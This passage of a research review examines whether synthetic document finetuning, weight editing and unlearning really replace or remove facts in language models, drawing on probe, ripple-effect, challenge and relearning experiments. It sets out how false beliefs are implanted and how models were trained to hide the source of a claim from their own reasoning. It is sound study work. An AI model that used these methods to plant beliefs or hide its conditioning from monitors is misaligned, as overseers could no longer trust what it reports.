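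AltPO currently has the best evidence that it removes knowledge, as measured by a test that played no part in its training. Its depth score of 0.816 is above the threshold that best separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't, and its output probabilities are close to the retain model's. This may be because AltPO trains the model to give plausible wrong answers, as a model that had never encountered an author would probably do. The result so far covers only a one-billion-parameter model and invented authors.

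## Do models trained on documents stating a falsehood represent it as true?

Results from a standard truth probe suggest that SDF usually makes a model represent a false claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, still picks out most of them. This probe may be detecting disbelief or only a trace of the training.

### How SDF implants a claim

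Unlike a ROME edit, which ties one subject to a new answer, SDF gives the model a whole account in which the false claim makes sense. Slocum and colleagues adapted a method that had appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. They implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights, in four steps:

1. They wrote a "universe context", the description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence, it credits the discovery to a Dr Elena Marconi in 2018. It adds brain scans, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that made better predictions as a result.
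2. A language model listed types of document, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and then criticised and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tuned the chat model to predict each next token of this text, apart from the marker. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

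Because of the last step, removing the addition would restore every original answer, just as subtracting a ROME edit would. The truth is trivially recoverable in this sense. The experiments below concern what the model represents while the addition is in place.

The third step is meant to stop models from bringing up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong, as they did without the marker and the web pages. One model trained on a false account of how an ALS drug won approval, for example, mentioned the drug in advice about writing a novel. With the marker, a model can learn to raise the subject only after the marker appears.

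Slocum and colleagues also tested changes to the documents. Making them consistent with the world description and direct in their support for the claim helped a great deal. Making them realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known institutions made no difference. For direct questions, 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well as 40,000 varied documents, but the varied documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in related questions. An answer that agrees with the claim when the question is direct is therefore weak evidence that the claim is integrated with the model's other knowledge.

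The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. The usual LoRA addition had rank 64, but a rank-one addition, the same kind of change that ROME makes, implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents, though poorly after one. The comparison isn't exact, because ROME changes only one matrix and a LoRA addition usually changes many. But it suggests that direct edits are shallow more because of what they optimise than because they are small.

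### Four classes of claim

The researchers chose 24 claims and grouped them by how hard they expected each one to be to implant.

| Class | Number | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
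| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air, which seals its cracks | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

A model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, so the model has no original answer about later events for SDF to replace. This class of claims can therefore show whether SDF adds a claim, but not what happens to an older truth. Slocum and colleagues also built the class around surprising real events, such as the fall of Assad, so the false versions, in which the event didn't happen, were often more plausible than the truth.

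The grouping rests on judgment, but a measurement on the unedited model supports it. Before any training, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. This probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well SDF worked on most of their behavioural tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. SDF works best on false claims that the model already considers relatively likely, so any average over claims depends heavily on which claims are included.

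### What a standard truth probe finds

For the standard probe, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression on activations from layer 35 of the edited model. They took the activations at the end of right and wrong answers to 200 multiple-choice questions, none of which concerned the implanted claims. Each question described something, such as a Colombian airline, and asked which of two categories it belonged to.

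The researchers then applied the probe to 40 questions about each claim, testing both the answer that fit the claim and the one that fit the truth. For gravity, they counted a question as flipped only if the probe classed the inverse cube answer as true and the inverse square answer as false. A probe that guessed at random would flip a quarter of the questions, and one that classed everything as true would flip none.

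After SDF, the probe classified all but the most egregious false claims as true on a high share of questions. Slocum and colleagues report that SDF and prompting fooled the probe, but AlphaEdit, the third method they compared, did not.

This is evidence against the simplest form of suppression, in which the model still represents the original fact as true and only its output changes. Layer 35 is less than halfway through this model's 80 layers, so SDF changed more than the last steps before an answer.

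However, the question format makes this result weaker than it looks. Both options appear before the answer, which is a single letter. By the time the model processes the letter "B", it may already have computed which letter it would output, and the probe could be detecting whether "B" matches that letter. If so, the probe adds little to asking the model. When answers were written as ordinary chat replies, SDF flipped the probe's classifications less often. That result is hard to interpret, because in this format the probe also classified many of the false claims as true in the unedited model.

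### Why can a prompt flip the same probe?

A prompted model still stores the original fact, because its weights haven't changed, and when challenged it abandons the false claim much more readily than an SDF model does. But the standard probe classifies the claim as true in both models. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues say a high error rate on truth probes suggests that a model genuinely believes the implanted claim. By that standard, prompting should also produce belief, but they conclude from the challenges that it doesn't.

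The probe may be tracking which answer is correct in the current conversation. Someone answering questions about a novel can mark "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" as correct without believing that Holmes existed. Similarly, a system prompt that presents a claim as established could lead a model to treat the claim as correct in that conversation without representing it as true of the world.

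Alternatively, the prompt may actually change what the model represents as true, until something contradicts it. For each claim, the researchers had a language model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. A person who hears a persuasive false report may also believe it until somebody objects.

In a further test, the researchers added an instruction telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Agreement with the false claim, as measured by the probe, then fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, as it had in the models' answers. Both explanations fit this result, because the instruction is a reason to doubt the claim and also changes which answer is appropriate. But the instruction changed the probe's results without changing the weights, so the probe cannot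 be measuring a fixed store of facts.

In a prompted model, attention heads can retrieve the false claim from the system prompt. In an SDF model, the text contains both options without favouring either, so the flip must come from the weights. Training has changed which answer the model treats as correct by default, but it may have left the original fact in place, as prompting does.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also warns that an SDF model may be playing a role or may hold the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions but struggled to maintain it when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models mostly kept to the claim under the same instruction. This is evidence that they aren't role-playing, though a model that holds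 a belief only in some contexts could also pass the test. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content and not on how the model acquired it. If so, better training documents might do little to make beliefs consistent across contexts.

### A probe trained to find implanted falsehoods

An implanted claim could resemble true statements more than false ones and still differ from real knowledge in some consistent way. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained what they call adversarial probes. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it had to learn many claims at once. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, using 40,000 documents per claim, or 1.6 million in all, with no added web pages. They also chose 20 subjects on which the model received no extra training.

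This gave 60 subjects, each with true and false statements. The researchers trained a linear probe on layer 15 with 59 of the subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They labeled the statements according to the real facts, so the probe tested on each implanted falsehood had been trained on the other 19 with correct labels. The implanted truths served as a control against a probe that merely detected SDF.

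The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. Every claim it missed was implanted with SDF, so this probe, unlike the standard one, distinguishes SDF from prompting. Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. However, the procedure showed only that no direction it found using the other subjects carried over to these claims, and a nonlinear probe or a larger set of examples might do better.

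The misses about later events are not evidence that SDF replaced anything, since the model had never learned the truth about them. The three claims about earlier events are better evidence, because the training data could have included real reports of those events. But these are only three claims in one small model, which may have known such recent events only weakly before SDF.

The researchers also repeated the experiment without the implanted truths, so that the probe could use any trace of SDF. The probe then detected more of the claims about earlier events, though two of the five still often passed as true. All the claims about later events again passed as true.

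The probe's success depends on how plausible the claims are, which suggests one way it could work. SDF on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity doesn't change most of what a model has learned about tides, orbits and the length of the year, and this knowledge is evidence for the inverse square law. A claim that conflicts with all of it may produce different activations from a claim that conflicts with a single news report. The probe could detect that conflict even if the model no longer represented the inverse square law itself as true.

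### Does a detectable difference mean disbelief?

Slocum and colleagues warn that it need not. To see what an adversarial probe had picked up, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a small share of texts. Researchers can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is active. The team compared the probe's direction with each feature's direction and examined the 20 closest matches, some of which are shown in the table. Features with positive numbers count towards "true", and those with negative numbers count towards "false".

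| Texts on which the feature is active | Match with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical physics, such as a snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Things described as normal, in statistics or in society | +0.34 |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |

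We would expect the first two features if the model disbelieved the claims. The third is ambiguous, since a model that represents a claim as hypothetical has neither fully accepted nor rejected it. The features for normality and caution look more like a by-product of how the documents are written. They often present the claim as unexpected but true, and they contain words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. Documents about true claims presumably contain less of this language, which would explain why the implanted truths didn't stop the probe from using it.

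This analysis describes the probe as a whole. Because the probe also had to classify ordinary facts, it would have needed features for falsehood whatever the implanted claims looked like. Measuring how active each feature is on the implanted claims would show more directly whether the model represents them as false, hypothetical or only odd.

Fine-tuning also leaves traces unrelated to truth. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can be used to identify the subject from them. Slocum and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, after SDF without the usual precautions. They ran the model on 2,000 unrelated web texts before and after training and averaged the difference in activations. When they decoded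 this average into words, many were related to the implanted claim.

A behavioural test supports the same reading. The researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. After SDF without the marker and web pages, some models named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when told they had learned something true. The models singled out the subject, but apparently not because they represented the claim as false.

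Such a trace could still lead a model to doubt the claim. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might infer from the trace that the claim was planted.

### Training on documents marked as false

If SDF only teaches a model that a certain kind of document contains the claim, labelling those documents as false should make that pattern easier to learn and weaken the implanted belief.

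Slocum and colleagues began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed the false details. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. The models could recognise the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. The original Llama model also rated many of the standard SDF documents as highly synthetic, but still adopted their claims when trained on them. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF made no difference.

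The claims did not take hold when the researchers replaced the documents with conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. Without that instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim when tested. They suggest that training had changed the part of the model that handles role-play without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction also reduced belief when placed before documents, but it prevented belief for every class of claim only in conversations.

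Whether a text is labelled as false therefore seems to matter less than whether the model can produce it by playing a role. However, these tests scored only the models' answers. Applying the truth probes to models trained on labelled documents would show whether the warnings affected how the models represent the claims.

### One model that accepts any claim in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. With prompt-conditioned SDF, Sutradhar and Roger instead tried to train a single model to treat any claim as true when it appears inside a particular tag in the system prompt. This method combines the two techniques that made the standard probe fail, since the claim is in the prompt but training determines how the model treats it.

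A language model generated 10,280 false claims in 31 subject areas, using the same four classes as before, and other models wrote several hundred documents about each claim. During training, each document followed a system prompt with its claim in the tag, and the model learned to predict the document but not the prompt. Some documents were about true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. To keep the model's other answers unchanged, the researchers also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims that weren't in the training data.

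The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt or the tag as its source. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The untrained model's rate was low partly because it often cited the prompt when it acted on a claim. In one comparison, 30 percent of its responses acted on the claim, but only 8 percent did so without citing the prompt.

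The method worked less well on claims from other sources. With 4,000 training claims, the rate was about 0.6 for false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 for claims from the researchers' own generator. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in about 90 percent of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent. It therefore seems to have been mostly following an instruction.

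Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's activations with the Jacobian lens. They counted how many of the top ten words were English or Chinese terms for falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. These are the counts just after the model has read the claim in the tag:

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
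| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim in its documents | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | False claims from other models' documents | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, and not seen in training | 0.013 |

After ordinary SDF, the sign of falsity almost disappears for the implanted claim and remains for others, which matches the standard truth probe's results. But it is weaker for those other claims than in the original model. This fits another effect of ordinary SDF, which raised the average probability the models gave to made-up things being real from 0.008 to 0.343. SDF on one claim may therefore make a model somewhat more likely to treat false claims in general as true, although this can't explain the much larger change for the implanted claim.

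The original model's count of 0.534 seems to conflict with the finding that a prompt can make a truth probe classify a false claim as true. But the two studies used different models and very different prompts. Slocum and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger put a bare statement in a tag. Testing both kinds of prompt on one model, with both the probe and the lens, would show whether the prompt's persuasiveness accounts for the difference.

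The low count for the prompt-conditioned model is harder to interpret. Its training rewarded it for following a tagged claim with supporting text, which makes "false" a very unlikely next word. The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so the count could fall for this reason even if the model still represented the claim as false in some form it no longer expresses.

In another test, Sutradhar and Roger put well-known falsehoods in the system prompt. Without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. With the tag, it was 1.46 for the original model and at most 0.01 for the trained ones. Most of the fall was therefore general, since it occurred even without the tag. A lens fitted separately to each trained model gave the same results, so the fall probably wasn't just due to the original lens no longer working.

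The falsity count also did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend. When Sutradhar and Roger objected twice to each claim, the correlation between the count and how often the model still maintained the claim was only 0.03.

To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses. A response earned the reward only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the source, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose, but it was defined almost identically to the reward. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before. In one failed run, the written reasoning shrank to almost nothing on every response, and the belief rate was 1.0.

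After the successful runs, the model tended to defend a claim less often when the claim had more falsity words (correlation −0.37). The reward had not involved the lens, so the count of falsity words could still serve as a separate check on belief. It would be much less useful as a check if researchers also trained the model to lower it.

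## Does the original truth return in related questions, under challenge or after retraining?

Whether the original truth returns depends mostly on how researchers changed the model. After direct edits to the weights, the new answer often doesn't carry over to other kinds of question, and the original sometimes comes back. After SDF, the original seldom returns, even under sustained challenge, unless the implanted claim contradicts basic knowledge. After unlearning, retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts brings back most of the others.

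A model's answers to related questions are evidence of whether it still represents the original truth, because changing one fact should change what follows from it. A model that has replaced radium with krypton should also change its explanation of why Curie's notebooks are radioactive. If the edit only blocked the word "radium", the explanation should stay the same. But the old explanation may survive because the model stored it as a separate fact, and a new one may appear because the model is reasoning from a claim it has only been told to accept. These tests are therefore most useful when researchers also run them on comparison models, especially one known to still represent the truth.

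### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the name "ripple effects" to the changes that should follow from an edit. They built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, with questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited one. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and shows how their six tests work:

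| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe |
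| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | Still yes |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods could install a particular fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Results were better with larger models, and edits to well-known entities caused more logical errors. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on the two-step questions. Other tests from the same year used questions of two to four steps, and performance fell further as the number of steps grew. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

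How locate-and-edit methods work may explain some of these failures. ROME changes how one MLP layer responds to the name "Prince". A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, so the layer may receive a different key and produce the same output as before the edit. The old answer could then return even if the edit completely overwrote the association at Prince's name.

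Failures can also come from facts that the model learned separately. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, an edit that changes Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change his country of residence. But the model may have learned from many texts that Messi lives in France, and it could still give that answer after the edit without continuing to represent Paris Saint-Germain as his team.

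Success on the benchmark is also ambiguous, because a model can work out the consequences of a new claim while the original fact remains intact. The best scores came from stating the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026) finds the reverse in models that use software tools, where writing to the residual stream can control a familiar answer without making the model recompute what depends on it.

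The share of wrong answers that fit the original fact would be the most useful figure for judging what remains inside the model. A model that still gives Tyka Nelson as Prince's only sibling has kept its old answer, while a random name may only reflect confusion.

### Negations and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used simpler questions that need no extra facts. One of their edits changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. They gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should name a language other than English. They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the plain one.

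They applied nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama 3 8B Instruct completed with the edit's target word after AlphaEdit. The last two columns should be low.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
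|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly tie a name to a word, largely regardless of the surrounding sentence. We would expect this because the edit acts when the model processes "Darrieux", before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore receives the same key and returns the same value in both cases, and only later computation can take the "not" into account.

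Their further claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on Wiki-CounterFact the edited Llama models gave the target word after "is not" in only 4 to 8 percent of cases. Where edited models did fail, editing may not be the only cause, since Yoon and colleagues found that unedited models often ignore "not" too. To isolate the effect of the edit, researchers need to know how often the unedited model completes the same negated prompts with "French".

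A model edited to say "English" instead of "French" fails the negation test if it says "English" whether or not the sentence contains "not". This failure shows that the new association is shallow. It doesn't show whether the old one remains, because the model hasn't gone back to saying "French".

The true-or-false version gives more direct evidence about the old fact. Liu and colleagues asked edited models to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 65 to 94 percent of facts, depending on the editing method, but judged the matching statement as the edit required for only 27 to 37 percent. So the model often gave the new answer but did not accept a statement of it as true.

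Suppression would produce this pattern, but so would an edit that only makes the word "English" likely, because the statement already contains that word and the edit never targeted the answer "true" or "false". Heavy editing could also make a model answer "false" more often in general. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model on the statement with "French" in place of "English", and on unrelated true and false statements. If it answered "true" for French and "false" for English, and judged the unrelated statements well, this would be good evidence that it still used the original fact.

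The edited Qwen models accepted 46 to 55 percent of the new statements on ZsRE, clearly more than on Multi-CounterFact. The new answers in ZsRE are normally correct, while those in CounterFact are false by design, so some of the edited models' verdicts may reflect how believable a statement was before the edit.

### When a model states the new answer but does not choose it

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 ZsRE questions with three recent methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then told the model to answer from its own memories and choose from a list containing the original answer, the new answer and, in one version, an "uncertain" option. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't select it from the list.

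| Measure (percent) | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when the test supplies the earlier tokens of the answer | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Writes the new answer unaided | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Selects the new answer from the list | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

The first row shows how teacher forcing, a common testing method, inflates success rates. The test gives the model each correct token before it predicts the next, so a model that would have started with the wrong word still gets credit for the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that single edits succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports, and identified teacher forcing as the most serious cause. When an original answer seems to return, the edit may therefore never have removed it outside the test.

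Surface compliance was much stronger for RLEdit and UltraEdit than for AlphaEdit. RLEdit raised the share of new answers the model wrote by 54 points, but the share it selected by only 8. AlphaEdit raised these shares by 60 and 46 points respectively. However, it also disturbed unrelated answers the most, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks fell as edits accumulated.

The list is a fairer test than the prefixes used by Xie and colleagues because it includes both answers, not only the original. But choosing an option is a different task from writing a name, so an edit that makes certain words likely after a question may have little effect on the choice, whether or not the original fact survives elsewhere.

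The original answers in this experiment are also usually wrong. For example, when the unedited model was asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, its output was "Aubert", and the edit replaced this with the correct answer, John Russell Hind. The main results therefore show whether a model's old answer survives a correction, but they don't show whether a true answer survives when an edit replaces it with a false one.

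Gu and colleagues came closer to that case when they edited the corrected models a second time, on the same 1,000 questions but towards false answers. The models then selected the false answer in 56.6 percent of cases after AlphaEdit, 8.4 percent after RLEdit and 8.0 percent after UltraEdit. A third round edited the models back towards the true answers. After AlphaEdit, they selected the true answer in 56.8 percent of cases, well below the 79.4 percent of the first round. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to residues that each edit leaves behind, but general damage from 3,000 edits could also have contributed.

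They also placed short passages before the questions. When the passage supported the original answer and was written by the unedited model, AlphaEdit's rate fell from 79.4 to 5.9 percent. When it supported the new answer, the rate rose to 93.5 percent. But the same kinds of passage also shifted the unedited model's rate, from 33.7 percent to 14.0 percent when they supported the original answer and to 88.5 percent when they supported the new one. Models tend to follow text in their prompt, so an old answer that returns after a passage states it may come from the passage and not from the weights.

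### Does a model use an implanted claim elsewhere?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models apply an implanted claim without being asked about it. They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF on their 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, there were three kinds of question:

- **Downstream tasks**, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications**, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs because of its oven temperatures.
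- **Fermi estimates**, or rough calculations from stated assumptions, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth and left out ambiguous answers, so hedging between the two would hardly show up in the scores.

Prompted and SDF models both used the false claims widely, though less so for egregious ones. For example, SDF on a false inverse cube law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false claims. The SDF claims also persisted when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although the training documents were in English, and when the researchers surrounded a question with up to ten distracting clauses. SDF is therefore unlikely to have only taught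 the models to respond to certain wording.

One set of answers shows the limits of such tests. After implanting the claim that traders unconsciously favour Fibonacci prices, the researchers asked each model to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the fictional research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't mention it. A model can thus cite a claim in its explanation without the claim having much effect on the result. The SDF model's higher figure could also be chance, since each model gave only one answer.

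The prompted model's weights still contain the original fact, yet it used the false claims about as widely as the SDF model did. Wide use of a false claim therefore cannot show that a model has lost the original fact.

### Does the truth return under challenge?

The prompted model is more informative in tests that put pressure on the false claim. It certainly has the truth, so a test that brings the truth out of it might do the same for an SDF model that had only suppressed it. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of pressure:

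| Challenge | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is told it was trained on something false and should answer from common sense | Belief falls sharply | Little belief remains | Belief falls slightly |
| The model has to find what is false in a text that fits the claim | Often finds it | Little belief remains | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible claims |
| A second model argues against the claim for four turns | Often gives up the claim | Little belief remains | Mostly defends the claim, except for some egregious ones |

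The models differed, for example, on the claim about Kansas, where voters in August 2022 rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. When told to doubt their training, the prompted and AlphaEdit models said that the amendment had been defeated, but the SDF model still said that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When asked to find the error in a text, the prompted model gave the share of voters who had rejected the amendment, 59 percent. The SDF model objected to a detail about the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

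The debate was less effective at bringing out the truth. After four turns, the prompted model had called its story "problematic" but had not said that the amendment had failed. Since the prompted model certainly represents the truth, an SDF model's failure to state it in the same debate is weak evidence that the SDF model no longer represents it. The instruction to doubt and the request to find an error are better tests, at least for this claim.

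Even those tests favour the prompted model in one respect, because the false claim appears in its prompt and is therefore easier to identify as the one to reject. An SDF model has no such text in its context. It keeps stating the false claim when challenged, which shows that it doesn't readily distinguish that claim from its other knowledge. But the original fact may still be in its weights even if the challenge doesn't retrieve it.

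The inverse cube law is the clearest case of conflicting answers, since the SDF model used it to solve physics problems but marked it as false in a critique. The critique prompts state that something in the text is wrong, so the model has a reason to look for the least plausible statement. It could find that statement by recalling the inverse square law, or by noticing that an inverse cube law fits poorly with what it knows about orbits. To check the prompt's effect, researchers could give the model a text with the correct law and tell it that the text contains an error. If the model rejected the correct law as often as it rejected the inverse cube law, the critique would be weak evidence of what the model had kept.

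**More reasoning** barely changed the model's belief in implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, including asking it to think for 30 steps or for a simulated working day. Its belief stayed about the same up to 1,200 tokens, after which it only repeated itself. It changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't teach models to question their firm beliefs. If so, the stability of the implanted claims partly reflects how the model reasons, and a model trained to check its own assumptions might recover more of the original truths.

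**Contrary evidence** had mixed effects. SDF models kept to their false claims when told that these conflicted with other facts about the world, often replying vaguely that the matter required "nuanced understanding". But when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the false claims fell substantially. The researchers then gave an unedited model search results that supported the falsehoods, and its answers changed about as much for most kinds of claim. As with the passages used by Gu and colleagues, the search results themselves can explain the change in the SDF models, so the change is not evidence that a suppressed truth has returned.

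Putting a falsehood in **conflict with another goal** helps test whether a model is only pretending to believe it. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true, then described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, this model dropped the falsehood far more often than the SDF model did. This suggests that SDF models are not just pretending while still able to give the true answer when it matters.

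In tests on models with between one and 72 billion weights, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or grew with size, even though larger models might be expected to notice more contradictions with what they had learned before. For plausible claims, the behavioural results, like those of the standard truth probe, indicate that the falsehood has become the model's default answer. They also distinguish SDF from prompting more clearly than the probe does.

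### Changes to beliefs that nobody targeted

Implanting a false claim may make its consequences more credible to the model, which is a sign that the claim has been integrated, or it may make the model worse at telling true from false in general. The second effect could look like a successful implant, because a model that accepts more falsehoods of every kind will also accept the implanted one.

Truth-probe measurements on two small Llama 3 models show why control statements are needed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, SDF raised the truth scores of related statements but also shifted those of unrelated ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores of unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but the effect on related ones was less consistent. The gap between the scores of plainly true and false statements narrowed in both models. Training the larger model on mathematics had a similar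 effect, so a change of subject matter may explain some of the narrowing.

Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single claim made their models much more likely to say that invented things were real. The original truth might therefore fail to return after SDF partly because the model has become worse at rejecting false claims in general. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' SDF models could still recognise some of the least plausible falsehoods. A direct test would repeat the challenges with false claims that the model was never trained on. If the model also failed to reject those, its failure to reject the implanted claim would be weak evidence of anything specific to that claim.

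### Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing others

Retraining offers a different kind of test for unlearned models. Retraining on a forgotten fact can simply teach it again, so earlier studies measured how quickly the fact came back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that these studies lack a reliable baseline for how quickly a model would relearn a fact that had really been removed. A retain model can provide that baseline, but making one would usually be far too expensive for facts learned in the original training.

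Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of these facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model recovers the facts it was not retrained on, the retraining cannot have taught them. Those facts must still have been in the weights, and the retraining must have undone whatever was keeping them from the output.

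They also define removal mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact completely, the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the correct year been 1949. High accuracy on untrained facts means that I must be above zero. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because some other procedure might still recover the answers.

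Deeb and Roger mainly studied Llama 3 8B. They tested GradDiff, RMU and training on incorrect answers, and in their main results they included only models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

both on the untrained facts. Retraining the original model as well controls for the possibility that the extra training just makes a model better at multiple-choice questions. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

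The 88 percent recovery rate overstates how much information survived, because guessing also earns some credit. If each question has four options and the original model scores 80 percent, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25 percent by guessing, a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent corresponds to a score of 70.4 percent, which is 45.4 points above guessing. The original model scored 55 points above guessing, so about 83 percent of its advantage was recovered. The correction is small, and most of the knowledge was evidently still there.

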